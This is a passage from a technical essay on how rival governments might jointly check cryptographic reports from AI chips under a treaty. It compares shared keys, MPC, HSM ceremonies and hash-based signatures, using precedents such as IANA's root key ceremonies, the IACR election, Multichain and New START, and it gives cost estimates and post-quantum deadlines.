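5. The officers stay in the room until the staff deactivate the module.

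The organisers stream each ceremony live and publish its script. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) lists roles including safe controllers, a system administrator, and internal and external witnesses. An outside auditor reviews the controls every year. The review for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions, according to IANA (2026).

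If the modules at a site fail, staff can restore the key from encrypted backups. Seven outside volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts those backups, and any five can rebuild it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share. If staff lose track of even one package while moving copies of a key between the two sites, they must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service.

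The public policy sets the PIN on every officer's card to 11223344, so the PIN protects nothing and security depends on the safes, the witnesses and the modules. This is reasonable when everyone trusts the operator of the building. Rival governments would want their own PINs, because the host of the site could open the safe in private and take out three cards.

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key signing ceremony in El Segundo, staff found a fault that kept them out of a safe holding material they needed, according to *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* by Kim Davies (2020), who runs IANA's services. A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock, The Register reported. On 15 February, Davies (2020) reported that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start at midnight UTC, about three days late. Each ceremony prepares signatures months ahead, so internet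 users noticed nothing, as IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) had promised.

Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers at home, so four of these outside representatives sent in their safe-deposit keys and staff stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The staff made nine months' worth of signatures instead of three because nobody knew when the next normal ceremony could take place. IANA had changed its policy that month to allow this. The ceremony formally met the quorum rule, but for one day the operator's own employees held a quorum of keys. The officers consented because they trusted the staff. In the same situation, rival states would have to choose between handing their credentials to the host and letting the checking lapse.

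Replacing the root key is slower still, because every server that checks DNS signatures has to learn the new public key first. The first change came in October 2018, a year behind schedule and eight years after the system began. ICANN meant to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted its plans. It then abandoned a key created in 2023 because the modules' maker was ending support for them, and moved to a new supplier, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*.

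The second change took place as planned on 11 October 2026, nearly two years after the new key was first published. Four days later, ICANN said that the change was complete and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, which runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

IANA has a budget of $12.1 million for the 2026 financial year and the equivalent of 24.6 full-time staff, according to ICANN's *IANA FY26 Operating Plan and Budget* (2025). These figures cover all of IANA's work, which includes much besides the root key. Dedicated costs include outside technical audits and the replacement of key facilities, according to ICANN's *Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) FY26 Q3 Management Financials* (2026). ICANN can promise to fund PTI because it expects an income of about $150 million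 a year. A treaty body would depend on contributions from its members, and a member that wanted to slow the checking could pay late.

The machines that hold the keys or shares must run unattended, day and night. A million chips that report hourly produce almost 8.8 billion reports a year, and nobody can gather three officers for each one. The DNS root key ceremonies are a better model for rare events, such as loading keys, replacing cards or approving firmware, than for daily chip checks. They take place every three months, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes, and one safe can jam for three days without harm.

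### A lost key and a shared account

In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, held an online election using a voting system called Helios. Helios encrypted the ballots, and each of the three election committee members held part of the key needed to decrypt the result (IACR, 2025).

All three key holders had to take part in decrypting the result, so that no two could collude to read individual votes. One of them then permanently lost his part of the key. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's notice, which called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could learn the result, and the association had to start the vote again. It chose a 2-of-3 rule for the new election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*.

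heise online's *WTF* observed that the cryptographers had evidently worried more about collusion than about locking themselves out. If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails 14% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule 0.7%. Expertise did not prevent the loss, since the trustee who lost his part was Moti Yung, one of the three inventors of the polynomial tags for many receivers.

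An association that loses the key to an election can hold the election again within weeks, but if too many governments lost their shares of a permanent chip key, inspectors might have to visit every chip. Requiring each government to prove every year that it still has its share, as IANA does with its volunteer key holders, would reveal a lost share while enough others remained to replace it.

Multichain failed in the opposite way. Its service let people move cryptocurrency between blockchains by holding the original coins while their owners traded substitutes. Its terms promised that MPC nodes "incapable of one-person control" guarded the coins, according to the customer that sued it in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (High Court of Singapore, 2024). On 7 July 2023, somebody moved assets worth more than $127 million out of Multichain's wallet. The customer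 blamed the chief executive's complete control over the assets. The defendants took no part in the case, so the judge's account rests mainly on the customer's version, and he made no finding about who was responsible.

Multichain's own statement describes the same main weakness. Chinese police detained the chief executive on 21 May 2023. When his colleagues contacted the node operators, they learned that the operators' access no longer worked. According to the statement, which Binance reposted, all the node servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account, and nobody else could log in. The police also confiscated his devices, Blockworks' *Multichain* reported. Even if the cryptography split the key perfectly, detaining the one person who could log in was enough to defeat it.

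Governments are unlikely to share a cloud account, but they could share less obvious dependencies. If five custodians buy the same server, run the same MPC program or rent space from the same company, that supplier could disrupt all of them at once. My estimate of five minutes of downtime a year would not hold if one faulty update went to all five on the same night.

### Replacing shares without touching the chips

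Custodians can also limit the damage from stolen shares through *share refresh*, which gives each of them a new share of the same key. Shares stolen earlier become useless, and the chips need no change.

The toy 3-of-5 split from earlier hid the key 13 in a parabola, with arithmetic that wraps around at 17. To refresh it, each government secretly picks a random parabola that equals 0 at *x* = 0, and sends every other government one point on it. Each government then adds the points it receives, and the one it kept from its own parabola, to its old share. Suppose the five parabolas add up to 4*x* + 3*x*².

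| Government | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 | 4 |

After the refresh, governments 1, 2 and 3 compute 3·15 − 3·10 + 15 = 30, which is 13 modulo 17, the same key as before. A spy who stole the old shares of governments 1 and 2 and the new share of government 3 gets 3·8 − 3·7 + 15 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17, because old and new shares can't be combined to recover the key.

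A dishonest government could spoil the key by using a parabola that doesn't pass through the origin. The hash-based checks on a dealer could be adapted to catch this, and the custodians should test the new shares on a known report before they erase the old ones. A government sends each of the others 16 megabytes for a million chips with one permanent 16-byte key each, or about 29 gigabytes for five years of split daily keys.

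With the MAC that combines ten ordinary keys, the governments can't replace one string without changing every tag, because each string is itself a key inside the chip. With a shared HSM, the governments can issue new cards and cancel the old ones, but they must also destroy any backup that the old cards can open.

*Re-sharing* moves a key to a different group or a different threshold. Governments 1, 2 and 3 can each split their own share, as though it were a key, and give one piece to every member of the new group. Each new member multiplies the pieces from governments 1, 2 and 3 by 3, −3 and 1 respectively, and adds the results to get its share. The key never appears in one place. A state that joins the treaty can become a custodian this way without any work on the chips.

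Departures are harder, because no one can prove that a state has erased its old share.

| What happened under a 3-of-5 rule | What the others should do |
|---|---|
| A thief copied one or two shares | Refresh, and erase the old shares |
| One state left, and at most one other might side with it | Re-share among the rest |
| Three states that once held shares from the same round might now work together | Put new keys in the chips |
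| Somebody assembled the key or leaked it | Put new keys in the chips |

Refreshing the shares protects against thieves because honest owners erase the old shares a thief still needs, but it doesn't protect against owners who keep theirs. Suppose one state leaves in year 1, another in year 4 and a third in year 8, and the remaining members refresh after each departure. If all three kept their shares from the first round, they can meet in year 9 and rebuild a permanent key. Raising the threshold in the meantime wouldn't stop them, because the old shares still work with the original threshold. A state that changes sides without leaving could use its old share in the same way.

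Keeping the shares inside tamper-resistant modules makes them harder to copy secretly, but each state holds its module in its own building. Keys that expire daily reduce the danger, since old shares can't be used to forge reports for past days. The custodians would still have to replace the keys for future days.

If each chip already shares a secret with each loyal government, those governments can set up new keys remotely, using the same procedure as for a late joiner. But those secrets are already separate keys for each government, which could use its own to check the chip's reports directly.

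Tested code for refreshing MAC keys may be slow to appear. In NIST's call for threshold schemes, Brandão and Peralta require teams to prove that their schemes resist participants who actively cheat, but only ask them to discuss how to recover from attackers who move from one participant to the next.

### How cooperation stops

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let either side withdraw on three months' notice. In February 2023 Russia instead announced that it was suspending its participation, a step the treaty didn't provide for, and said it would keep to the limits on weapons. It stopped exchanging data and notifications. Inspections had already paused in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had refused to resume them. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld its own data and most notifications over the following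 months. Both countries kept announcing ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

A custodian could stop taking part in chip checks overnight while keeping its share of the key, so the others can't count on a notice period in which to refresh the shares. If one of five custodians stops answering and its rival retaliates by doing the same, a 3-of-5 check needs all three that remain. If each custodian's equipment works 99% of the time, checks would then be unavailable for about 11 days a year. If another custodian refused, they would stop altogether.

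The remaining three states could re-share the key under a 2-of-3 rule, but only while all three cooperate. The states would have to agree in advance who may order this and after how many days of silence. With separate keys, if a state stops checking reports, the others lose only its vote. In either case, the treaty should treat sending reports from a state's own chips and helping to check everyone else's as separate duties, so that a dispute over one doesn't automatically end the other.

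### What it might cost

The figures below are an estimate for five states and a million chips that report hourly. The unit costs are assumptions rather than quoted prices:

- **Staff.** A person costs $250,000 a year. Filling one post around the clock takes five people.
- **Separate keys.** Each state employs four people in office hours, since a report that arrives at night can wait until morning.
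- **Shared HSMs.** Two sites have five technicians each. Each state also keeps one observer at each site around the clock, because the modules hold whole keys while they run, and has two people at home. That makes 70 people.
- **MPC.** Each state fills one post around the clock and employs five engineers, which makes 50 people.
- **Sites.** A secure room costs $0.5 million a year, or $1 million if the states guard it jointly.
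- **Equipment.** A module or server costs $50,000 and lasts five years. The separate-keys scheme needs 10 and the others 20 each, including HSMs for inspectors to dismantle.
- **Links.** An ordinary line costs $20,000 a year for each state, and a private link between two capitals $100,000. MPC uses ten private links.
- **Audits.** Each costs $0.2 million. Separate keys need one per state. With shared HSMs, every state audits both sites, and with MPC, every state audits its own site and the common software.
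- **Development.** Separate keys take 4 person-years and the other schemes 40 each, spread over five years.

| Yearly cost, $ million | Separate keys | Shared HSMs | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Sites | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Equipment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Links | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Audits | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Development | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **8.9** | **23.8** | **20.3** |

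The totals exclude the cost of loading the keys, inspecting silent chips and running the treaty's own institutions. They are similar to the two real budgets available for comparison, IANA's $12.1 million and the roughly $16 million a year for Clipper's escrow system in 1994. The estimate may be somewhat low, because it allows $340,000 to $445,000 per employee, while IANA's budget is about $490,000 per employee, including all costs.

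Round-the-clock staffing affects total costs most. The shared HSMs would cost $11.3 million a year if the states accepted cameras and seals in place of observers, and $36.3 million if they insisted on two observers each. MPC without night staff would cost about $14 million. Whether HSMs or MPC would be cheaper therefore depends on how much the states distrust the sites. Separate keys remain cheapest under comparable staffing.

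The number of chips has little effect on the cost. The MPC servers measured on a local network could comfortably handle ten million chips, and the links could easily carry the traffic. With the slower 2017 protocol, which tolerates a dishonest majority, each government would need 27 machines for a million chips, at about $1.4 million a year. A year of the most expensive scheme in the table would cost less than 0.1% of the roughly $30 billion price of the chips.

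Replacing the keys in person would add substantially to this budget. Visiting a million installed chips in a year would take 40 mixed teams and $20 million in staff time. Separate teams from each state would cost $100 million before travel, more than four times the yearly cost of the shared HSMs.

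## Would signatures built from hash functions remove the need?

Much of the burden of shared custody comes from guarding secrets. Governments that hold shares of a key need secure rooms, share refreshes and rules for members who leave. With digital signatures, they would hold no chip secrets. A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, but signatures built only from a hash function should withstand one. NIST has approved three such schemes: LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA.

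### From one bit to a million reports

To sign a single bit with Lamport's one-time signature, the simplest hash-based scheme, the chip picks two random secrets and publishes the hash of each. It releases the first secret to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the released secret and compare the result with the published value. To sign the 256-bit hash of a report, the chip needs 256 such pairs and releases one 32-byte secret from each, for a total of 8,192 bytes.

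Winternitz signatures are shorter because they sign several bits at a time, using the kind of one-way chain that TESLA uses for delayed key disclosure. If the report is a single digit from 0 to 9, the chip picks two secrets, hashes each nine times in a row and publishes the two final values. To sign the digit 4, it releases the value at step 4 of the first chain and the value at step 5 of the second, since 9 − 4 = 5. A government hashes the first value five more times and the second four more times, and accepts the report if the results match the two published values.

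The second chain is a checksum that prevents forgery. To change the 4 to a 6, a government could hash the first value twice more. But it would also need the second chain's value at step 3, and nobody can run a hash function backwards from step 5 to get it. Changing the 4 to a 2 fails on the first chain for the same reason. A checker can only move forwards along the chains, so checking one signature doesn't help it forge another.

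Full-size versions work the same way. As Kelsey, Lucks and Lang (2026) explain in *Haystack*, the signer splits the report's hash into four-bit digits and appends checksum digits. A 256-bit hash gives 64 digits and the checksum adds three, so the signature is 67 values of 32 bytes, or 2,144 bytes. Signing and checking each take about 500 hashes on average.

A *Merkle tree* turns many one-time keys into one public key. With eight one-time keys, the chip hashes each public key into a "leaf", then hashes the leaves in pairs to get four values, then two, then one. The last value, the root, is the chip's public key. When the chip signs with key 3, it also sends leaf 4, the value above leaves 1 and 2, and the value above leaves 5 to 8. A government can recompute the root from the signature and these three values, and so confirm that key 3 belongs to the chip.

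A chip that reports every hour would take roughly 120 years to use up a tree of 2^20 one-time keys, about a million. Each signature includes 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes. Building the tree takes about a billion hashes, or about two minutes on a processor core that computes ten million a second. LMS and XMSS both work this way and differ mainly in how they prepare the inputs to the hash function.

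### What a reused key gives away

If the chip signs 4 and later signs 1 with the same one-time key, it releases steps 4 and 1 of the first chain and steps 5 and 8 of the second. A forger can then start from step 1 of the first chain and step 5 of the second to sign 2 or 3, which the chip never signed. With full-size signatures, the forger searches for a false report whose digits all fall in the exposed ranges.

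Kelsey and colleagues list ordinary accidents that cause reuse, such as a failed write to memory or a backup that restores an old counter. Under a treaty, the host state might also cause reuse deliberately. It controls the chip's power supply, and if it cuts the power after the chip signs but before the chip records which key it used, the chip may use that key again. The chip should therefore record the key as used before it signs, so that a power cut wastes one key out of a million.

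SLH-DSA doesn't require the chip to record which keys it has used. It has so many keys that the chip can choose one by hashing its own secret together with the report, as *SLasH-DSA* explains, and each key that signs reports remains secure after a few uses. Trees of one-time keys certify these keys. Each tree signs the root of the tree below it, and the root of the top tree is the public key. The chip doesn't store the keys or trees because it can recompute any part of them from a short secret.

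Physical attacks remain a danger. *SLasH-DSA* (2025) describes breaking SLH-DSA with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. An error in a lower tree can make the one-time key above it sign both the right root and a wrong one, which amounts to reusing the key. A host state can cause errors in a chip it holds, so the chip should compute each signature twice and release it only if the results match.

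### Sizes and speed

ML-DSA, the general-purpose signature that NIST standardised alongside SLH-DSA, isn't hash-based. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with more than a thousand dimensions. The table shows the size of each signature and the traffic from a million chips that report hourly. The LMS and XMSS figure assumes 32-byte hashes and a tree of 2^20 keys.

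| Method | Bytes per report | Traffic per hour | Chip must remember used keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate MAC tags | 80 | 80 MB | No |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 2.4 GB | No |
| LMS or XMSS | about 2,800 | 2.8 GB | Yes |
| SLH-DSA, small version | about 7,856 | 7.9 GB | No |
| SLH-DSA, fast version | 17,088 | 17.1 GB | No |

*Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) calls SLH-DSA impractical for busy blockchains, because a block of 1,000 transactions would carry 17 megabytes of signatures. Chip reports are a much lighter load, since even the fast version of SLH-DSA needs an average of only 38 megabits a second for a million chips.

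Signing with SLH-DSA is slow. It takes more than a million hashes per signature with standard parameters, according to Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas (2026) in *Threshold Signing for Standard Hash-Based Signatures is Expensive*. At ten million hashes a second, that is about a tenth of a second, a negligible delay for a chip that reports once an hour. Checking a signature takes thousands or tens of thousands of hashes, so one or two processor cores could probably handle the 278 reports a second that a million chips produce.

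### Which devices can sign

Most AI-chip designs that support hash-based signatures appear to use them for checking firmware rather than for signing reports. For example, Caliptra, the open security block for data-centre chips, has a command that verifies LMS signatures so that the rest of the chip can check its firmware, according to CHIPS Alliance. CHIPS Alliance also says that permanent fuses hold a hash of the manufacturer's elliptic-curve key and its LMS or ML-DSA key. Caliptra uses its own key pairs for the chip's identity and measurements, and it can sign on behalf of the software that answers attestation requests. The CHIPS Alliance (2025) roadmap adds ML-DSA-87, a stronger version of ML-DSA, in version 2.0, but doesn't show which AI chips contain which version.

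This division makes sense for manufacturers. A maker signs firmware a few times a year in a guarded facility, where staff can keep track of used keys. A chip that verifies the signature needs no secret or counter. Signing reports with LMS would require every chip to protect a counter from its owner.

No AI chip on the market appears to sign its reports with LMS, XMSS or SLH-DSA. But the only cryptographic operation these schemes need is hashing, which AI chips already do, so a firmware update might be enough to add them to many chips. The chips would also need somewhere safe to keep the private key and, for LMS or XMSS, the counter.

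Governments' own equipment is further along. According to Thales' *CKM_ML_DSA*, the company's HSMs can sign and verify with ML-DSA from firmware 7.9.2. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2026) reports that the American testing programme had validated 81 implementations of ML-DSA and 33 of SLH-DSA by March 2026.

### What the United States requires, and by when

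The deadlines come from three authorities. The White House's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), covers the most important civilian federal systems. The NSA sets the rules for "national security systems", which handle classified and military work. Stern (2026) summarises the NSA's timeline. NIST's draft guidance covers approved algorithms generally.

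| Date | Requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must support the NSA's algorithms, with some exceptions | NSA |
| 2030 | All equipment in national security systems must be capable of quantum-resistant operation | NSA |
| 31 December 2030 | High-value and high-impact civilian systems must set up encryption keys by quantum-resistant methods | White House |
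| After 2030 | RSA and elliptic-curve signatures deprecated | NIST draft |
| 2031 | All national security systems must be quantum-resistant | NSA |
| 31 December 2031 | High-value and high-impact civilian systems must use quantum-resistant signatures | White House |
| After 2035 | RSA and elliptic-curve signatures disallowed | NIST draft |

The order also told regulators to propose, by 19 December 2026, a rule requiring certain federal contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. *The 2027 Procurement Gate* notes that the NSA lets systems with an existing validation keep their approval while that validation lasts.

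The NSA's requirements bind only national security systems and their suppliers (NSA 2024), so they don't oblige an AI chip to sign its reports to a foreign government with a quantum-resistant scheme. But a chipmaker that wants those customers has to support the NSA's choices, which are ML-DSA-87 for general signing and ML-DSA-87, LMS or XMSS for firmware. *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0* (Preuß Mattsson) reproduces a notice that allows only the single-tree versions of LMS and XMSS. SLH-DSA isn't on the NSA's list. Lattice signatures such as ML-DSA will therefore probably reach AI chips first, and governments that wanted hash-based reports under a treaty would have to ask chipmakers for them.

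Rivals may be less comfortable with a lattice scheme that an American agency selected. With a hash-based scheme, each government could nominate a hash function and the chip could attach one signature per function. A forger would then have to break every one of the hash functions.

### Who says which key belongs to which chip?

Signatures move the custody problem to the certifying authority, which could register its own key pair under a real chip's serial number and sign false reports with it.

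The governments could share this job without sharing a secret. This arrangement is an inference from how the parts work:

1. Each chip creates its key pair and outputs its 32-byte public root. The governments' staff read the root directly from the chip at the factory.
2. The governments compile a register of serial numbers and roots, which takes up about 32 megabytes of roots for a million chips, and build a Merkle tree over it.
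3. Each government signs the root of the register with its own key, using whichever scheme it trusts.
4. Outsiders accept the register if at least three of the five signatures are valid.

The five signatures would take up less than 90 kilobytes in total, even with the fast version of SLH-DSA. A chip could use 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to prove its place in the register to anyone.

Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, compares this kind of counting with schemes that produce one joint signature. With counting, no party can approve alone, and each member can replace its signature scheme without affecting the others. However, the verifier must be able to count signatures. This is no obstacle for governments running their own software, but it is a serious one for a chip in the field whose circuits accept exactly one signature from one key.

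The governments could share control of firmware updates if Caliptra's fuses contained the hash of a key they controlled jointly. The chip would then load only firmware that enough of them had approved, with no change to its verification code. Several teams have designed ways to sign jointly with ML-DSA keys. One design, Mithril, works with at least six parties and takes under a second when the signers are on different continents, according to abstracts that NIST published. Another, Quorus, handles up to 64 parties if a majority are honest. Both let the parties create the key together, without a dealer. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) lists distributed certificate authorities as a use for such schemes.

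Hash-based keys are harder to share because most joint signing schemes rely on arithmetic that turns shares of a key into shares of a signature. Hash-based signatures lack this structure (De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini, *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures*, 2026).

### Haystack: splitting the table instead of the key

The solution from Kelsey and colleagues starts from the fact that a Winternitz signer doesn't have to hash anything secret when it signs. It can compute every chain in advance and store the values in a table with one row for each chain and one column for each step. It then signs by looking up one entry in each row.

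A trusted dealer creates the one-time keys and splits every table entry with XOR. To sign the digit 4, each government looks up its share of entry 4 and sends it to an *aggregator*, which combines the shares. The other entries in the row stay hidden. The aggregator doesn't need to be trustworthy, because it can't forge a signature without a full set of signers.

Each one-time key fills a table of 67 rows of 16 entries, or about 34 kilobytes, so 32,768 keys need 1.1 gigabytes. So that the governments don't have to store that much, the dealer gives each one a short secret key from which it can compute its shares. The dealer publishes the XOR of each entry with every government's share of it. The aggregator stores this file, typically between 0.1 and 10 gibibytes, and uses it to cancel out the shares.

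Giving out Shamir shares of the table would be unsafe. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a dishonest government C could sign one message with A and a different message with B using the same one-time key, and then forge signatures. Haystack prevents this by reserving separate one-time keys for each group of signers. A 3-of-5 rule has ten possible trios, so each gets a tenth of the keys, or about 100,000 from a tree of a million. Under a 10-of-20 rule, each group would get five keys from the same tree. The team considers thresholds up to 5-of-9 workable.

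Reserving keys for particular groups is useful among rivals because the dealer can leave some groups out. Suppose A and B are allies, C and D are allies, and E is neutral. If the dealer leaves out the trios ABE and CDE, every signature needs somebody from each alliance. An ordinary 3-of-5 rule would let either trio sign.

### Why a proof of impossibility doesn't rule it out

At NIST's January 2026 workshop, a day after the Haystack talk, Kumar presented a proof that seems to contradict it, titled *Black-Box Threshold Signing of Hash-Based Signatures is Impossible*. "Black-box" means each party may feed inputs to the hash function and read the outputs, but the parties never jointly hash an input that stays split among them. Doerner (2023) treats this restriction as a good test of whether a protocol will be practical, since joint hashing is slow.

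The proof that Kondi and colleagues give runs roughly as follows:

1. All the parties but one are dishonest. They follow the protocol, help to make a valid signature, and keep a record of every input they hashed.
2. The security of a hash-based signature comes only from hidden hash inputs. In Lamport's scheme, somebody who knows both secrets can sign either bit. So anyone with all the inputs used to create a signature can forge another.
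3. The dishonest parties lack only the inputs of the one honest party. If there are enough parties, they can fill the gap with random guesses and still forge often enough to break the scheme.

The third step applies only when there are more parties than hashes in one verification, which means thousands or tens of thousands of parties. It would be irrelevant to five governments, but schemes such as SLH-DSA fail with only two parties, because they derive their secrets by hashing one master key, and whichever party computes that hash has to know the key.

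The proof assumes that there is no dealer and that the parties prepare nothing in advance, but Haystack has a dealer who prepares every one-time key before the first signature. Kondi and colleagues also show that black-box signing of *k* messages needs at least *k* steps of preparation. Haystack fits this pattern, since its published file grows in proportion to the number of one-time keys. Under both results, governments must either trust a dealer or compute hashes jointly. Extending Haystack to SLH-DSA would require an impractically long setup and an impractically large file.

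For rivals, the dealer poses the same problem as the Clipper workstation because it sees the whole key. They could instead compute the dealer's tables jointly. In a rough test by Kondi and colleagues, two parties took about 0.3 seconds to compute one chain of 15 hashes. At that speed, the chains for a tree of 1,024 one-time keys would take about six hours, which is tolerable for a key that approves a few firmware updates a year. A single SLH-DSA signature would take more than five and a half hours. Both estimates are based on unoptimised code, and five governments would need a more demanding protocol.

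Other designs are at an early stage. Porechna describes a research preview called PRAWNS that would let governments release only the chain values for an agreed message. Its safety rule would require four of five signers if one or two governments were corrupt. Its designers haven't yet shown how to create the key without a dealer. NIST lists another hash-based plan, TALH, among the talks from autumn 2026.

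### One last MAC for each chip

Chips already in the field may have a MAC key that governments share but no certified signature key. The governments could use the MAC once, to enrol a hash-based key, and never again. No source appears to have proposed this for AI chips, so the steps below are an inference:

1. New firmware has the chip create a hash-based key pair.
2. The chip sends its serial number and public root, with a tag made with the old MAC key.
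3. The governments log the message and jointly check the tag.
4. If the tag is valid, they add the root to the register and sign it.
5. From then on they accept only signed reports from that chip and ignore its MAC.

With GMAC, the governments could jointly check a million chips in a single batch in less than a minute. If the chip's MAC key has no other use, they don't need multiparty computation. They can close the log and then publish the key, so any outsider can repeat the check.

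Enrolment shortens the period in which collusion is useful. Three states that leave the treaty years later can pool their old shares and rebuild the MAC key, but nobody will accept tags made with it. The governments would also save most of the estimated $20 million a year that joint checks cost.

However, a forgery during enrolment does more damage than a forged report, because it lasts for the life of the chip. A host state that colluded with three custodians could suppress the real chip's message, enrol a key of its own and then sign clean reports indefinitely. Inspectors could visit a random sample of a few hundred chips and check their roots against the enrolled ones, which would probably expose a fraud that affected 1% of the entries. All the governments also have to trust whoever supplies the new firmware, since it could leak the private key.

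The method suits only a narrow group of chips. If a chip shares a separate key with each government, it can send five tags with its root, and each government can check its own tag without a joint computation. If a chip has a sound elliptic-curve key, it can sign the new root with that key, provided enrolment finishes before anyone has a large quantum computer.

A chip needs to enrol only once if it reserves the last one-time key in each tree to sign the root of the next tree. It then never has to fall back on the MAC.

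### Where MACs might survive

Few old chips are likely to be unable to make hash-based signatures. A chip that can run HMAC with any key can also make Winternitz signatures, because HMAC with a published key works as an ordinary hash function. The exceptions are chips whose MAC circuit accepts only one locked key and whose firmware nobody can change. These chips can't enrol a new key either, so the governments would have to share the checking for as long as the chips stayed in service, or replace them.

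Very small controllers, such as those in battery-powered seals or location beacons, might struggle to send a 2,800-byte signature instead of a 16-byte tag. Regenscheid names satellite navigation and messages between vehicles as cases where larger signatures may cause trouble. Computation is less of an obstacle, since Kelsey and colleagues expect smart cards to handle an LMS signature. Where bandwidth is the problem, delayed key disclosure keeps the tags short and needs no custodians. These limits on bandwidth and computation don't apply to an AI chip in a data centre.

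**Distrust of newer signatures.** A government may reasonably hesitate over lattice schemes, whose mathematics has had less scrutiny than RSA's. This concern is a weak argument against hash-based signatures, because HMAC and KMAC also depend on hash functions and a serious break would probably threaten them too. A less serious break might harm neither the signatures nor the MACs. For example, attackers can easily find two inputs with the same MD5 hash, yet no practical forgery against HMAC with MD5 is known. SLH-DSA doesn't rely on such collisions being hard to find either.

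GMAC and CMAC rely on the AES cipher, so they would remain secure even if every hash function were broken. But much of the process for sharing a key would be vulnerable, because the custodians use hashes to commit to their numbers, catch a dishonest dealer and keep their logs consistent. A government that trusted only AES would do better with a separate key for each state, which requires no hashing if the MAC is CMAC.

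A government could rely on both signatures and symmetric tags. The chip could attach five separate tags to every signed report, adding 80 bytes, and each government could require both its own tag and the signature to be valid. A rival would then have to defeat the signature scheme and also steal that government's key to forge a report it would accept.
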